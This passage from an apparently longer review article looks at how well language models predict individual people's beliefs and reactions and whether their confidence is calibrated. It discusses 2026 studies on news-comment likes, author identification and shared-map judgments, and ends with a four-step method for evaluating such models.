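People's beliefs about their partner's feelings were harder to predict. No model explained more than 1.8% of the variance in how sure people were that their partner liked them. For false uncertainty, the best method averaged 0.3%. The models' estimates of false uncertainty clustered near zero, as if people were always right about what their partner felt. People also did poorly. Their estimates of a partner's liking explained 2.7% of the variance after the same kind of correction, so much of the information may not be in the conversation.

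#### What "more than chance" measures

None of the participants stated a probability, so Sicilia and Alikhani converted each rating into the probability that it would exceed a rating drawn at random from the dataset. They then asked the models how certain a person was of being, for example, "more satisfied than would occur by chance".

Suppose 25% of users give a rating of 1 to 3, 35% give a 4 and 40% give a 5. A user who gives a 4 gets a probability of 25%, because 25% of ratings are lower. A user who gives a 5 gets 60%. The method needs no extra questions and puts everyone on one scale. It also gives a "true" probability for the false-uncertainty task. If Ben's liking for Anna is higher than 70% of ratings and her guess of his liking is higher than 20% of ratings, her false uncertainty is 0.20 − 0.70 = −0.50.

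The drawback is that the number measures how strong a feeling is compared with other people's, not how much doubt the person has. Someone who is quite sure of being fairly satisfied gets 25%. The number would also change if the other people in the dataset were harder to please, even if this user felt the same. Some of the models' poor raw performance may come from how odd the question is, since most readers would call a user who gives 4 out of 5 satisfied. Sicilia and Alikhani acknowledge that the method does not suit many beliefs about future events, such as whether a deal will happen. A better test would ask people for their probabilities during the conversation.

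### Which comments a reader will like

Actions are easier to check than beliefs. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) tested two sizes of the open model Ministral 3 on 783 readers of RTL.lu, a news site in Luxembourg, before and after fine-tuning on 3,247 other readers. Each model received between 3 and 72 of a reader's earlier likes and dislikes from the site's comment pages and predicted the next one. Its confidence was the probability it assigned to the token for "like" or "dislike". The simple baseline was the reader's own past share of likes.

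| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past share of likes | 59.0% | 0.064 | 0.248 | 66% | 63% |
| 3B, untuned | 49.1% | 0.165 | 0.281 | 66% | 65% |
| 8B, untuned | 53.6% | 0.200 | 0.294 | 75% | 72% |
| 3B, fine-tuned | 70.9% | 0.009 | 0.188 | 73% | 64% |
| 8B, fine-tuned | 75.8% | 0.006 | 0.162 | 78% | 66% |

Before fine-tuning, token probabilities hardly tracked accuracy. The larger model was more accurate than the smaller one but worse calibrated, and it was almost as confident when wrong as when right. Longer histories made it more accurate but less confident. After fine-tuning, accuracy and confidence both rose as the history grew.

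The baseline in the table is weak. About 61% of all reactions were likes, so always forecasting a 61% chance of a like would give a Brier score of about 0.238, better than the baseline and both untuned models. The larger fine-tuned model still improves on that score by about a third.

It is less clear how much of the gain is specific to the individual reader. Fine-tuning may have taught the model which comments most readers like, and the study has no baseline for a comment's general popularity. Predictions improved with longer histories, which suggests that some of the gain is personal. But in Ahn and colleagues' data, two fine-tuned models predicted individual deviations less well than their untuned versions. One of the two matched the spread of human answers much better after fine-tuning, so its answers varied realistically but were matched to the wrong people.

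An ECE of 0.006 also averages over all readers, so errors about individual readers could cancel out.

### Confidence in other guesses about people

Other results from 2026 suggest that a stronger model isn't automatically well calibrated about individuals. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could identify the work of a young author. Several treated a passage's style as a sign of the author's age, and the models that did this most often were also confident, reporting 73% to 88%. In five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher when the model was wrong. For three of the models, a developer who sent only the low-confidence answers to a human checker would have missed the answers that most needed checking.

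In *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026), a small vision-language model judged what two people with different maps had in common. When it could see both maps, its average confidence was 91% and its expected calibration error was 0.17. The error was 0.09 when the right answer was "yes" and 0.40 when it was "no". Splitting the cases by the right answer inevitably produces some contrast, but an assistant that assumes people share its information will fail when they don't, which is when it needs a model of them.

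*PerSPL* (2026), a method for learning preferences, fits a separate isotonic regression for each user to convert the model's scores into probabilities. It leaves a response out of further training when the probability is too close to 50%. Fitting each user separately accounts for people using the same scale differently, but it needs enough labelled choices from each person.

### Judging a model of one person

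A developer can test such a model in four steps:

1. Score it against base rates. The comparison should include the average answer to each question and the person's own past average. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) adds predictions from demographic facts, using a lookup table, a regression and a random forest. The developer should then shuffle the model's predictions among people who answered the same question. If the score barely changes, the model has learned about the question and not the person.
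2. Hold out people and not only answers. Hiding some of Anna's answers tests whether a model that has studied her can predict new ones. It does not show how the model will do with Ben, so the developer also needs people who contributed nothing to training, to the baselines or to any rescaling of the probabilities.
3. Score confidence separately from accuracy. The developer should report a calibration error and a ranking score, and break both down by kind of person and length of history. One person rarely provides enough data alone. The median reader in the RTL.lu data had 13 reactions, and a true rate of 70% measured from 13 reactions has a standard error of about 13 points.
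4. Retest after the person changes. The developer should first ask the same questions twice, a few weeks apart, to find out how much the answers vary anyway. The second test should follow a real change, such as a new job or a change of mind.

The last step matters because a long history can make predictions worse, as it did for the learner that did not allow for a swapped coin. Language models also have trouble tracking mental states that change over time. Saxena and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 20% on DynToM, a benchmark that tests this, and 33% when given worked examples.

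Regular recalibration does not always help. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) tested it on four successive blocks of film ratings, adjusting the confidence measure each time to fit the previous block. The average error was slightly higher than with no adjustment. After a real change, the model's confidence should fall within the first few surprising answers and recover as the model learns the new pattern. The developer can check this by plotting confidence and accuracy against the number of answers since the change.
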